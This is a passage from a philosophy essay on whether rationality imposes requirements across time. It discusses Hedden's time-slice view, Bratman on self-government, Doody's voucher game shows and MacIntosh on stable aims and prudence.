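Hedden names Bratman, Hinchman and Christine Korsgaard among those who stress that rational agency depends heavily on the capacity to form intentions that guide later acts. Bratman defends planning on practical grounds, and his later work adds a concern with self-government. Someone whose decisions never settled anything beyond the present moment would be responding to one situation after another, and it would be hard to say that she was directing her life.

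This gives stability a value that Hedden's account leaves out. It explains why a person might be sorry to discover that she is like Frank, even if each of his opinions were permissible when he held it. It also suggests that an agent's foreseeable losses might show that she cannot make decisions that bind her later selves, as a rational agent should be able to, rather than that her preferences are irrational. An agent who knew she could make such decisions would never carry out a tragic series of acts, because she could bind herself to a series she preferred.

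Hedden mentions this possibility to show that a loss alone does not reveal where the fault lies. The argument also has a gap, because an ability can be worth having even if it is not irrational to lack it. A coin would help the traveller escape Death, for example, but the traveller is not irrational for lacking one. The ability at issue is also not always an advantage. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb Insurance with an unpredictable coin, an agent who chooses one step at a time does better than one who settles on a whole plan.

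Self-government is also not a reason to keep every plan that a policy chooser would keep. A person who resolves to drink only one glass of wine governs herself by sticking to that limit, but the agent who meets Omega never made a resolution.

### Why inconsistency looks like a fault

Suppose someone pays a nickel to trade her banana for an apple, and then pays another nickel to trade back. She seems to have acted foolishly, although each trade may have suited her when she made it. Defenders of time-slice rationality, who deny that rationality places requirements on a person over time, have to explain why she seems foolish. Doody (2019) does so in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, using two imaginary game shows.

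In one example, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You first put a $50 voucher in either box and then choose which box to take. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in B. A moment later you long for the mountains, so you take A, which has no voucher.

In the other, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and the host has rolled a die to decide which prize goes in which box. There is a five in six chance that the ranch is in B. You slightly prefer the ranch, so you put the voucher in B. You then learn that the ranch is in A, and you take A without the voucher.

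In both games, you bet $50 on which box you would want and lost. Putting the voucher in B was reasonable as long as you thought you were at least 50% likely to want B. But most people would judge you more harshly in the first game.

Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden the loss only in the first game. If you had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, you could have told a story in which you knew your own mind and everything went well. In the second game, nothing you did could have disguised the bad luck. People depend on one another and want teammates who are predictable and don't lose bets. They have therefore come to want a flattering and plausible story about themselves, and they can't give up this desire at will. Taking the skiing holiday was a poor way to satisfy that desire, so your mistake was about means and ends at a single time, although it looks like inconsistency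 over time.

This explains a difference that a general ban on worse sequences cannot, since you lost the same voucher in both games. It fits the Newcomb-like cases less well because their agents want only money. Doody replies that we should not fully trust our intuitions about such agents. If so, some of the embarrassment of paying 20 cents to prevent one's own purchase may come from imagining how it would feel to tell the story. But Doody's explanation does not change the calculation that the purchase would lose money.

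### A by-product of stable aims

If rational people's aims tend to last, agreement between their earlier and later selves might need no special explanation. Thomas Nagel objected that the theory that a person's desires are her reasons for acting permits absurd imprudence, because it could give her a reason today to do something she knows she will have reason to undo tomorrow. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, replies that having an aim limits how a rational person can change it. She is usually more likely to get what she wants if she goes on wanting it, so by her present standards it would be a mistake to stop.

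MacIntosh allows exceptions where other people respond to the aim itself. Suppose a prisoner cares only about getting a short sentence, and others will help him get one only if he comes to care more about keeping agreements. Given his present aim, he should then replace it. Similarly, if the hitchhiker could make himself want to keep his promise, he should do so in the desert, and in town he would pay because he wanted to. His earlier and later selves would agree because he had changed his aims, and he would never have to act against his preferences.

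In MacIntosh's theory, though, agreement is more than a by-product. He holds that once someone has preferences, her later ones are permissible only if she reached them from the first through revisions that did not work against her aims at the time. By that test, the old nobleman's politics at 60 may be irrational because of what he wanted at 20, while a lifelong rightist of the same age and in exactly the same state of mind would be blameless. Hedden's claim that only a person's present state matters rules out any such difference between the two men.

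The by-product view is still adequate for most decisions. A person with stable aims who responds properly to evidence will usually carry out her plans without a further rule requiring it. Being able to keep a plan against later temptation is also valuable when someone else rewards reliability. But stable aims do not guarantee that earlier and later selves will agree, since the buyer in Adversarial Offer has stable aims and still pays to stop himself from buying.

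Hedden's arguments give good reason to doubt that the buyer is responsible on Monday for a choice he can make only on Tuesday. They are less effective against a demand on the theory he follows, CDT, which leads him to count the same purchase as a loss on Monday and a gain on Tuesday. A critic can challenge Tuesday's valuation without making any claim about how the two valuations should relate. A causalist who defends both has to hold that an act can become worth more just because the time has come to choose it.
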